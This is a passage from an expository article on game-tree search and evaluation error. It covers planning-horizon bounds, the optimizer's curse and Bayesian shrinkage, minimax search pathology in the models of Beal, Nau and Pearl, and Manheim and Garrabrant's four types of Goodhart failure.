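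Without discounting, the program loses at most $2e$ on a single move. This guarantee is of little use in chess because $e$ is large for any program that can throw away a result. To see why, put the scores on the same scale as the true values, where a win is +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and suppose that every score is off by less than ½. A move that keeps a win then scores above ½, and a move that lets the win slip scores below ½. The same reasoning applies to keeping a draw, with −½ as the threshold, so the program plays perfectly. Any program that can throw away a result must therefore have an error of at least ½ in some position. Then $2e$ is at least 1, and the guarantee allows the program to turn a win into a draw on any move.

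For tasks of a fixed length, the loss has a finite bound even without discounting. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers a slightly different setting, in which a program computes values backward from the end of a task of $H$ steps, in jumps of $h$ steps. Each jump adds an error of up to $\epsilon$, and there are $H/h$ jumps, so the loss is at most $2(H/h)\epsilon$. For a task of 80 steps and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 8 with one-step jumps and 1 with eight-step jumps. Longer lookahead lowers the bound because the program relies on fewer approximations. A chess program that applies one fixed evaluation function at the depth limit gets no such benefit until its search starts reaching the end of the game.

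### When the agent has the wrong model

The bound also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action does and considers every plan. A chess program using alpha-beta meets both conditions, because the rules specify what each move does and the search skips only branches that cannot change the result. A robot that has learned from experience how its surroundings behave may not meet either.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* adds a term to its bound for each of these failures. As lookahead gets longer, the term for the evaluation function's error still shrinks, but the term for the model's error grows because a longer plan depends on more predictions. Another term measures how far the agent's plan falls short of the best plan it could have found.

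Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead. Their planner estimates a model from data and finds the best policy in that model. They evaluate the policy on the real task with a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but let the planner use a smaller $\gamma$. A discount factor of $\gamma$ means planning roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is about 100 steps for 0.99 and two for 0.5.

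They explain the effect as overfitting. At $\gamma=0$, only immediate rewards count. If the planner knows those and there are no ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the model predicts. As $\gamma$ rises, the model's predictions matter more, and the number of policies that are optimal under some model never falls. With 10 states and 2 actions, that number rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner choosing from more policies is more likely to find one that looks good only because of errors in the data.

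Their theorem turns this into a bound. With $n$ observations of every action in every state, rewards between 0 and $R$, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ policies that could be optimal, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R+\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of trusting the model, and it rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data. Their sum can therefore be smallest somewhere in between.

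The bound is too loose to be useful in problems as small as the ones they tested. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 observations of each action, $R=1$, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term is 90 and the second is more than 80 for 95% confidence, while the largest possible loss is 100. The theorem gives a reason to expect an intermediate horizon to work best, but the evidence that it does comes from their experiments.

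The experiment used 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each problem had 1,000 data sets of each size, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. In the problem plotted as typical, the loss fell and then rose as the planner looked further ahead. Across all the problems, the best planning discount $\gamma$ increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65 although the true discount was 0.99. So a planner using the true horizon did worse than one using a shorter horizon, even though computing time was not a constraint.

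A second experiment is closer to game programs because its model was exact. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a task in which a robot looks for valuable rocks on a grid. The search could simulate only a limited number of lines of play, so it could estimate future rewards only roughly. The robot always collected the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of lines rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Even with an exact model, then, searching deeper can reduce the reward if the search only samples from the model. With an exact model and perfect planning, a shorter horizon would save computing time but could not improve the policy.

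In practice, the planner has to choose a horizon without knowing how wrong its model is. Jiang and colleagues held back part of the data to test each candidate $\gamma$, and came close to the best fixed choice at every sample size they tried. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead describes a method that learns how quickly the model's errors add up around each state, and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate.

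### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even if scores are right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high. This selection effect occurs because some scores are too high and others too low by chance, and choosing the highest favours the ones that are too high.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for programs that learn the value of each action. Suppose $n$ actions are equally good, and each score has an independent error spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. On average, the highest score is too high by

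$$c=\epsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the highest score is too high by about 0.067 on average. Q-learning uses the highest score in the next state to update the score of the current one, so the excess passes back from state to state and can cancel the discount. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, an action one step before a goal-reaching action should score 0.95 if reaching the goal is worth 1. The update instead gives 0.95 × 1.067 ≈ 1.01, which makes being further from the goal look better than being next to it.

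In their experiments, a simulated robot with five actions had to find its way past an obstacle. With the learning method that worked best, the robot failed completely once $\gamma$ reached 0.98. With one of the weaker methods, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1. The researchers expected less trouble in games, where often only a few moves are good, because small errors rarely put another move above one that is clearly best.

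Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let $k$ be the option with the highest score and $m$ the option with the highest true value. Option $k$ scores at least as high as $m$ and has at most as high a true value, so its true value minus its score is no greater than the same difference for $m$. If the scores are right on average, the difference for $m$ averages zero. The difference for $k$ therefore averages zero or less, and the average is below zero whenever there is some chance of picking an inferior option. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution.

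For equally good options with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the average excess grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Options compared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the top score | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The excess shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the top score is too high by 0.54 on average, rather than the original 0.22, and the best option gets the top score 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the average excess is 0.07 and the best option gets the top score 98% of the time.

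### When comparing more options makes the choice worse

An option with an inflated score can still be a good choice. If ten options are equally good, the top score is about 1.5 too high, but the agent loses nothing by taking that option. Someone who budgets based on that score will still be disappointed.

Wider search can keep helping even as the inflation grows. Suppose the options' true values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score adds independent Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. Half the variance in the scores then comes from differences in true value. An option that scores $x$ has a true value of $x/2$ on average, so the highest-scoring option still has the highest expected true value.

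| Options compared | Average top score | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score overstates the value of the chosen option by 2.29 in the last row, more than in any other, yet that option is also the best in the table. This result depends on the extra options coming from the same population as the others and having equally noisy scores. It also depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors have heavy tails, so that huge mistakes are more common than in a Gaussian, a higher score does not always mean a higher expected value.

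The following case breaks both conditions. One option has a true value of 1 and an exact score. The other $N$ options have a true value of 0, and their scores have independent standard normal noise. The agent picks the good option only if every noisy score is below 1, which has probability $0.8413^N$. That is 0.84 at $N=1$, 0.18 at $N=10$ and under 0.01 at $N=30$. The average true value of the choice equals this probability, so the agent does worse as it considers more alternatives.

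Part of this damage comes from adding worse options, which can hurt even when all the scores are equally noisy. If the good option's score were as noisy as the rest, the agent would choose it with probability 0.76 at $N=1$ and 0.32 at $N=10$.

Unequal noise alone can also make an agent choose worse options. Suppose ten options have exact scores, ten have scores with noise of standard deviation 3, and all twenty true values come from the same Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The best exactly scored option has an average true value of 1.54. The highest-scoring noisy option has an average score of 4.9 but an average true value of only 0.49. An agent that picks the highest of all twenty scores will nearly always choose a noisy option, so adding the ten noisy options cuts the average value of its choice by about two thirds, even though they are as good on average as the other ten.

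Game programs can have this problem because a value network's scores are probably less accurate in positions unlike those in its training games. A wider or deeper search reaches more of these unfamiliar positions. If most of them are also bad for the program, the search resembles the case with one good option and thirty noisy ones.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy from Bayesian statistics. Before looking at the scores, the agent states what it expects the true values to be, which statisticians call a prior. It then combines each score with the prior and chooses by the result. If the prior has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a score $x$ has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjusted score is

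$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

The fraction is 1 for an exact score and close to 0 for a very noisy one, so the formula moves noisy scores most of the way back to the prior mean. When all scores are equally noisy and share a prior, their order stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice with a lower estimate of its value. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. In the example with twenty options, the fraction is 1/10 for the rough scores, so the best of them drops from 4.9 to 0.49 on average, below the best exact score.

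If the prior is right, choosing by adjusted scores eliminates the disappointment. Each adjusted score then equals the option's expected true value given everything the agent knows, and this still holds for the option it picks. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that the choices are also at least as good on average as those made by any other rule using the same scores, because the agent picks the option with the highest expected true value. Smith and Winkler left this point out.

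A wrong prior breaks both guarantees. In the earlier example, where the one good option has an exact score of 1, the agent might expect the noisy options' true values to be spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, when in fact they are all exactly 0. The agent then halves the noisy scores when it should ignore them, so a noisy option can still win if its score is above 2.

| Noisy options | Probability of choosing the good option, raw scores | With noisy scores halved |
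|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| 30 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.10 |

Halving the scores helps a great deal at $N=10$, but it fails if the search is wide enough. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, too wide a prior is also the likely mistake, because people who know little about the options tend to assume that almost anything is possible.

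One answer is to estimate the prior from the scores. In this example, the scores vary about as much as noise alone would cause. An agent that knew the size of the noise could conclude that the true values hardly differ and shrink the scores almost to zero. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical model uses this idea. Mudd and colleagues (2026) use a separate shrinkage factor for each option to reduce the harm from a wrong prior in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They report less bias than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when the data seriously violated their assumptions.

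Other methods don't need a prior. The agent can choose by one set of scores and then estimate the value of its choice from a second, independent set, which gives an estimate that is right on average. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) instead corrects the estimate to account for the option having been chosen for its high score. Both methods better estimate the chosen option's value, but they improve the choice only if the agent is willing to reconsider it.

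These remedies are harder to use inside a game search. An evaluation function normally gives a score without an estimate of its noise, so the program has no basis for choosing which scores to shrink. Its errors are also rarely independent. If it mis-scores a fortress, it mis-scores thousands of positions in the same way, so scoring more of them doesn't provide the independent second estimate that the correction needs. Shrinking can also hurt if the best moves lead to the positions that are hardest to score. A sacrifice that wins by a long attack would lose most of its high score, and the program would play a safer move.

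The calculations also cover only one round of selection. A search that selects again at every step, as some language models do over steps of reasoning, can add new inflation each time. In a two-player game, the opponent's turns have the opposite effect, because taking the lowest of several noisy scores gives a result that is too low. With ten moves, ten replies to each, equal true values throughout and independent noise of standard deviation 1, the lowest score after each move is about 1.5 too low on average. The highest of those ten lowest scores is typically about 0.7 too low. This error can't cause a wrong choice here, because all the moves are equally good. When the moves differ in true value, the effect of further plies on the decision depends on how the true values are arranged in the tree.

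## Mathematical models in which deeper search decides worse

In some mathematical models of games, deeper search chooses worse moves, an effect researchers now call search pathology. In his 1979 thesis at Duke University, Dana Nau proved that in some game trees each extra ply makes the choice more random. Donald Beal, a London lecturer trying to improve a chess program, reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model in 1980. Until about then, nearly everyone who wrote about game programs assumed that deeper search chooses better moves, and both men had set out to calculate how much better. They knew that deeper search helped real chess programs, so their results raised the question of what chess has that their trees lacked.

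### One ply in Beal's model

*The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) reprints the 1980 analysis. In the model, every position is either a win or a loss for the player to move and has the same number of moves, $b$. The evaluation function labels positions as wins or losses, and each label has the same small chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

A position is lost only if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. For the proportion $k$ of lost positions to be the same at every level, it has to satisfy

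$$k=(1-k)^b.$$

With two moves per position, $k$ is about 0.382. Suppose the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time and the program searches one ply from some position. There are three cases:

| The two positions it can move to | Frequency | Its own true value | The search is wrong if | Chance of that | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both won for the opponent | 0.382 | Loss | either label is wrong | 0.19 | 0.0726 |
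| One won, one lost | 0.472 | Win | the lost one is mislabelled and the other is not | 0.09 | 0.0425 |
| Both lost for the opponent | 0.146 | Win | both labels are wrong | 0.01 | 0.0015 |

The contributions add up to 0.1165, so searching one ply raises the average error from 10% to about 11.7%. The search reduces the error in the last two cases, which make up 62% of positions. But in the first case the error nearly doubles, because a single wrong label makes a lost position look won, and that increase outweighs the reductions.

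A program can still choose the correct move even if it misjudges some positions. Beal listed this among six possible reasons why his model disagreed with experience. In this model, however, deeper search also makes the choice of move worse. Suppose that exactly one of the program's two moves wins. Let $p_L$ be the chance that the search mislabels a lost position and $p_W$ the chance that it mislabels a won one. If the program tosses a coin when both moves get the same label, it chooses correctly with probability $1-(p_L+p_W)/2$. Repeating the calculation for more plies gives the following results.

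| Plies searched below each move | $p_L$ | $p_W$ | Average error | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 82.0% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% | 81.0% |

The error rate grows faster when each position has more moves. Beal assumed that errors are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, so each ply multiplies the error rate by $bk/(1-k)$. This factor is 1.24 for two moves per position, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With forty moves, an error rate of one in 10,000 becomes about one in 160 after four plies.

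### Why the moves end up with equal scores

Nau's trees are similar, but his evaluation function can return any whole number from 0 to some maximum. In each position where the choice matters, $m$ moves keep the result and $n$ moves lose it, so a program that picks at random is right with probability $m/(m+n)$. The main theorem of *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) is that, for almost every distribution of errors and all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$, the chance of a correct choice approaches this same probability as the search gets deeper. This happens because all the moves become increasingly likely to get the same backed-up score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

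In Beal's model with two moves per position, 38.2% of positions are truly lost. If exactly that proportion is labelled lost at the bottom of the tree, the proportion stays the same all the way up, but if it is slightly higher or lower, every two plies of minimax move it further away. An evaluation function that is wrong 10% of the time labels 0.382 × 0.9 + 0.618 × 0.1 = 40.6% of positions as lost. The search then labels 58% of positions as lost ten plies higher, 81% after fourteen plies and 99% after eighteen, so almost every move looks the same.

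The balance point also makes these trees strange as models of a game. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025) cites a proof by Judea Pearl that if the results at the bottom of the tree are independent and come from a finite set, the game's value approaches a single fixed result as the tree gets deeper. Unless the proportion of wins is exactly at the balance point, one side almost always has a forced win from the start of a long game.

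### Pearl's board-splitting game

The errors in these models are artificial, so Nau looked for the effect in a game with a sensible evaluation function. He used a game that Pearl had invented to study the speed of search methods. Each square of the board is randomly assigned a 1 or a 0, with a 38.2% chance of a 1, which keeps the game reasonably fair. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins; otherwise the other player does.

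The obvious evaluation function counts the 1s that remain. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a program using it chooses correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. He also tried a second game with the same board size, moves and evaluation function, but filled the squares differently. Every move in the tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a square contains a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero.

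| Search depth | Pearl's game, 15 moves from the end | Second game, 14 moves from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.568 | 0.922 |
| 7 | 0.555 | 0.954 |
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.973 |
| 12 | 0.555 | 0.981 |
| 13 | 0.501 | 1.000 |

In Pearl's game, a program's choices generally get worse as it searches deeper, apart from a small recovery at depths 11 and 12. At 13 plies, they are no better than a coin toss. At 14 plies, every choice is correct, because the search gets close enough to the end of the game for the count to determine the result.

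The evaluation function is much more accurate near the end of the game, so less accurate evaluations don't explain why deeper search decides worse. At depth 1, the program compares two boards of 16,384 squares each, and the board with the better count is the right choice 58.8% of the time. At depth 13, it counts 1s on boards of four squares. If it had to choose directly between two such boards, one won and one lost, it would be right 94.7% of the time. But each of its two moves leads to 4,096 of these small boards, and minimax has to combine their counts over twelve plies, which loses almost all of the information.

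Nau checked the calculation for Pearl's game by simulating 3,200 games of each length up to 14 moves, and the results agreed to within 4%. For the second game he had only simulations. His 1983 paper gave more accurate probabilities for that game at lengths up to 13 moves, and they were somewhat higher than before. Deeper search still helped at every step, raising the probability from 0.910 at depth 1 to 0.986 at depth 11.

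### Similar neighbours

The two games differ only in how the squares get their values, and Nau based his explanation on this difference. In the second game, positions that share most of their history also share most of their total, so strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. In Pearl's game, knowing that one move wins gives no information about the other. Chess is more like the second game in this respect, because each move leaves most of the board unchanged.

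Beal fixed his own model the same way in 1982. In a fraction $f$ of all positions, he made the moves either all wins or all losses, and he filled in the other positions at random as before. With 16 moves per position, searching deeper reduces the error once $f$ is above about 0.3. An error is most damaging when a position has exactly one winning move, because mislabelling that move alone makes a win look like a loss. If positions with a winning move usually have several, the search can mislabel one and still find another.

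To compare the model with a real game, Beal used the chess ending with king and pawn against king, for which complete tables of results exist. With a pawn on the edge of the board, all moves led to the same result in 86% of positions, compared with about a quarter if values had been random. From such counts he estimated $f$ at between 0.7 and 0.8, well above what the model requires.

This is good evidence for one small ending, but Beal's model probably exaggerates the benefit. At $f=0.7$ and 16 moves per position, each ply in his formula cuts the error rate to about a seventh. The model assumes that related positions have similar true values but independent errors. When an evaluation function misjudges similar positions in the same way, as it does with fortresses, the extra winning moves protect less against error.

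The number of moves per position also affects whether deeper search helps. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated both games with more than two moves per position. The table gives the chance of a correct choice seven moves from the end. At that distance, searching deeper still helps in Pearl's game if each position has only two moves.

| Moves per position | Pearl's game, depth 1 | Depth 5 | Second game, depth 1 | Depth 5 |
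|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.666 | 0.624 | 0.936 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.569 | 0.948 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.969 | 0.998 |

Nau also proved a theorem about when deeper search makes decisions worse. Suppose that every position has at least some fixed chance of getting the highest possible score, whatever scores the other positions at its level get. If this chance is above a threshold, deeper search makes it ever more likely that all moves tie at an extreme score. The threshold is 0.382 with two moves per position, 0.165 with ten and 0.056 with fifty, so with enough moves any such evaluation function becomes pathological. Neither game meets all the conditions of the theorem, but Pearl's game, unlike the second, meets the condition that neighbours have only a limited influence on a position's score.

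Most later writers accept some version of this explanation. *A min-max random game on a graph that is not a tree* (2024) reports general agreement that dependence between positions may remove the pathology.

### Games that can end early

According to Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, Pearl accepted that dependence between neighbouring positions removes pathology but thought that real games have too little dependence for this to happen. Beal's count for the pawn ending suggests otherwise, though nobody can make the same count for chess as a whole without knowing the true values.

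Pearl based his alternative on a calculation that, in games like his, deeper search helps only if the evaluation function loses more than half of its error with each further ply. Nau's figures for Pearl's game fit this quite well, even though he presented the evaluation function's improving accuracy in that game as a reason to look for another explanation. At depth 1, the chance of a wrong choice falls by only 3%, from 0.412 with 15 moves left to 0.399 with 14 left. It falls by nearly half near the end, from 0.098 with four moves left to 0.053 with three left. So the evaluation function improves quickly only near the end, where deeper search does help. The comparison is rough, because Nau measured wrong choices and Pearl's condition concerns the scores.

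No ordinary evaluation function for chess improves that fast either. But chess games can end at almost any point, and when a search reaches a checkmate, it has an exact value instead of an estimate. Pearl called these early endings traps and argued that a deeper search finds more of them, which makes up for the noise that minimax adds. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a mathematical result that a pathological tree stops being pathological if every position in it has a high enough chance of ending the game.

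Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper written in the mid-1980s, tested the idea on Pearl's game. The game always lasts the same number of moves, but some boards are obviously won long before the end. If one row contains only 1s, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row and finish on a 1. Likewise, a column of 0s wins for the other player. A diagonal of 1s wins for the horizontal player, who moves second and can always keep the part of the board that the diagonal still crosses. Abramson changed the evaluation function to give these boards extreme scores and count the 1s on all the others.

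One player then looked only at the next move while the other searched to various depths, with 100 random games for each setting. The new function was not pathological in any of the cases where counting 1s was. Counting 1s was also much weaker where it worked normally. A player searching ten levels into a twelve-level tree won 66 games out of 100 with it, compared with 90 using the new function. The samples were small, and the new function favoured the horizontal player, for whom it recognised more kinds of win. Still, the effect of deeper search changed direction, which a small bias in favour of one player doesn't explain.

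The experiments show that neither early endings nor similar neighbours are necessary for deeper search to help. It helps in Nau's second game, which has no early endings, and on Abramson's boards, where the squares are completely independent. Nau accepted this in his 1983 paper, writing that his results did not conflict with Pearl's and that several factors might be involved.

### Positions that are more than won or lost

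A third explanation concerns how these models represent mistakes. In Beal's model, the evaluation function is as likely to mislabel a position where one side has an extra queen as one that is nearly level. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek summarises a model he developed with Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, in which the true value of a position is a real number and the score adds Gaussian noise that is equally large at every depth. The model is otherwise the same as Beal's, but it isn't pathological.

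The difference arises because noise is more likely to change a win to a loss, or a loss to a win, when a position is close to level. If positive values are wins and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a position with a true value of 0.5 looks lost 31% of the time, but one with a true value of 2 looks lost only 2% of the time. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so if the present position is close to level, the positions just below it are too. Further down, more positions are clearly won or clearly lost, so the same noise misjudges fewer of them. Luštrek and his colleagues showed that this is enough to overcome the growth in errors that Beal found.

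Minimax also reduces some of the noise in this model. If two moves have the same true value and their scores have independent noise of standard deviation 1, the higher score has a standard deviation of about 0.83, because a score that is too low is discarded whenever the other is higher. The higher score is also about 0.56 too high on average because of the selection effect, but if this bias occurs below every move, it mostly cancels when the program compares the moves.

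The model requires true values that come in degrees. Chess has only wins, draws and losses, but Shannon's reason for scoring positions more finely applies here too. The model also requires large errors to be rare, and a fortress produces the kind of error that it treats as nearly impossible. It doesn't require early endings, or siblings that resemble each other more than other positions at their level.

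How far this explanation applies to an actual program depends on how many distinct scores its evaluation function can return. At each ply, minimax keeps one score out of $b$ and discards the rest, so very high and very low scores soon disappear. If the function has only a few possible scores, two may be left after several plies, and the search then behaves as it does in Beal's win/loss model. This happens sooner when positions have more moves. Wilson and colleagues report a 2006 finding by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko that the number of distinct scores needed to avoid pathology grows exponentially with the number of moves if neighbouring positions have independent values, but that a fairly small number is enough if the values are similar. Chess programs typically use thousands of distinct scores.

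Many distinct scores aren't enough to make deeper search help without the right kind of errors. With 15 moves left in Pearl's game, the evaluation function can return 16,385 different counts at depth 1 but only five at depth 13. In Nau's second game, the same function returns equally few scores near the bottom of the tree, yet deeper search still helps. The loss of distinct scores may explain part of the drop to 0.501 in Pearl's game, but the independence of the squares must also matter.

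*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes an attempt by Nau and colleagues in 2010 to combine these findings. They concluded that pathology is strongest when positions have many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values and the evaluation function has few distinct scores. Chess has many moves per position, which favours pathology, but its nearby positions have similar values and its evaluation functions have many distinct scores. The models explain why chess can avoid pathology, but not which of its features matters most. Nau and colleagues also found pathology in some parts of chess, although the game is not pathological overall.

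### Replacing or correcting minimax

Pearl suggested combining the scores as probabilities. If each score is the probability that the player to move wins from that position, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every move fails is the product of the opponent's chances of winning after each one. If two moves leave the opponent with chances of 0.6 and 0.7, the player to move wins with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. Minimax uses only the better move and gives 0.4.

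Nau tested this product rule on Pearl's game, using the proportion of favourable squares as a rough probability. Thirteen moves from the end, increasing the search depth from 1 to 11 raised the chance of a correct choice from 0.620 to 0.677 with the product rule, but lowered it from 0.616 to 0.521 with minimax. In his second game, where minimax works well, the two methods were within 1.3% of each other.

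When programs using the two methods played each other, however, the product rule won at most 55% of the games at any depth. It is clearly better only at certain points in the game, and a player who exploits one mistake can lose the winning position a few moves later. The product rule also can't be used with alpha-beta search, because every move affects the product, so the program can't skip any.

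Beal proposed searching selectively instead. His consistency search compares a position's own score with the score backed up from one ply below, and searches further only if they differ. If each score is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so agreement is a good reason to stop. He pointed out that quiescence search in chess programs already worked much the same way.

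Wilson and colleagues combined the two ideas by keeping minimax but tracking how likely each score is to be wrong. They began with the cases in Beal's table. Suppose a player has two moves and the evaluation is wrong with probability $e$, where $e$ is below one half. Searching one ply gives an error of $e^2$ if both moves win and $e(1-e)$ if one does, both smaller than $e$. The error increases only if both moves lose, when it becomes $1-(1-e)^2$. Any game that both players can win must contain such positions, so they expect every interesting game to be pathological at some positions, even if deeper search helps overall.

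Their method, error-minimising minimax, works as follows:

1. At every position, including those above the depth limit, the program applies its evaluation function and notes the function's error rate.
2. It searches the moves and backs up a score by minimax, together with the chance that this score is wrong.
3. If the two scores agree, it keeps the score and the lower of the two error rates.
4. If they disagree, it keeps whichever score is less likely to be wrong.

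In their example, the evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time and the program searches two plies with two moves at each. After the first move, the function rates both of the opponent's replies as lost for the opponent. The conclusion that the opponent is losing is wrong if either rating is wrong, so its error rate is 19%. But the function also rates the position directly after the first move as lost for the opponent, with an error rate of only 10%, so the program uses this direct evaluation instead.

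After the second move, one reply looks winning for the opponent. The conclusion that this move loses is wrong only if that reply is mislabelled and the other is not, which has a probability of 9%, so the program keeps the result of the search. It therefore rates the current position as a win through the first move. This rating is wrong only if the position after the first move is mislabelled and the one after the second is not, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have used the 19% instead of the 10%, giving 17.3%, which is worse than not searching at all.

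Wilson and colleagues tested their method, error-minimising minimax, on 10,000 instances of Pearl's game with two and three moves per position. With an artificial evaluation function that was wrong 10% of the time, it was the only method that did not get worse with depth, so the product rule does not always prevent the problem. With the count of squares as the evaluation function, the product rule did slightly better than error-minimising minimax, and both beat ordinary minimax. In Nau's second game, error-minimising minimax again did well, and with the artificial function it beat both the product rule and ordinary minimax.

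In these tests, the method used information that a chess program doesn't have. The researchers knew the artificial function's error rate in advance, and they estimated the error rate of the count of squares from many completely solved games. They also noted that the method assumes errors are independent, which real errors rarely are.

The method can't use alpha-beta pruning as it stands, because it has to search every move to calculate the error rates. A program would have to give up as much as half its search depth to avoid the positions where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, and the loss outweighs the benefit in any game where deeper search usually helps.

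## Theory of proxy failure: a score as an estimate and a score as the goal

In the models of Beal, Nau and Pearl, a program has the right goal, winning, but plays badly because its scores are poor estimates of how well it is doing. In other systems, the score is the only goal. Goodhart's law applies to both, but deeper search and further training can correct a bad estimate, while they can make a bad goal more damaging.

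### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It sorts these effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. Its examples come from teaching, wind measurement and public policy, but evaluation functions for games can fail in all four ways.

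Regressional failure is the selection effect, in which choosing the highest score also selects for favourable noise. When a value network scores thirty moves of about equal merit, the top move probably ranks first because of an error in its score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that it is the easiest of the four to handle, because Bayesian methods such as shrinking the scores correct for it.

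In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range, but selection pushes the system outside that range. Sometimes the proxy fails there because its formula was too simple all along. Shannon's chess formula gives 0.1 for each legal move, which is reasonable when the two sides differ by two or three moves. But bringing the queen out early can add about ten legal moves, which the formula counts as a whole pawn, even though the opponent can then gain time by chasing the queen. In other cases, the relationship between proxy and goal changes. A large material lead nearly always wins, except in a fortress, where it is worth nothing. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

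Causal failure occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by raising a proxy that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Suppose we train an evaluation function on grandmaster games. Grandmasters seldom give up a queen unless they have seen a forced win, so a player who has just given one up usually wins, and the function learns to score such positions highly. A program that uses it will give its queen away and lose, because the forced win caused both the sacrifice and the victory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a learned score may increase with length, and selecting by that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

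Manheim and Garrabrant include a simpler causal case, in which someone changes the measure directly and nothing else. The horizon effect fits this description. A program that sacrifices a pawn to push the loss of a bishop past its depth limit improves the score without saving the bishop.

Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. Friedel got his draw against the chess computer by creating a threat that he knew it would waste pawns to delay. An opponent like this can exploit the program without interfering with it, by steering towards positions where the score is wrong and the program's search for high scores leads it to moves that help the opponent.

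Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the person using the measure pays others according to it. They call these cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

### When no result can correct the score

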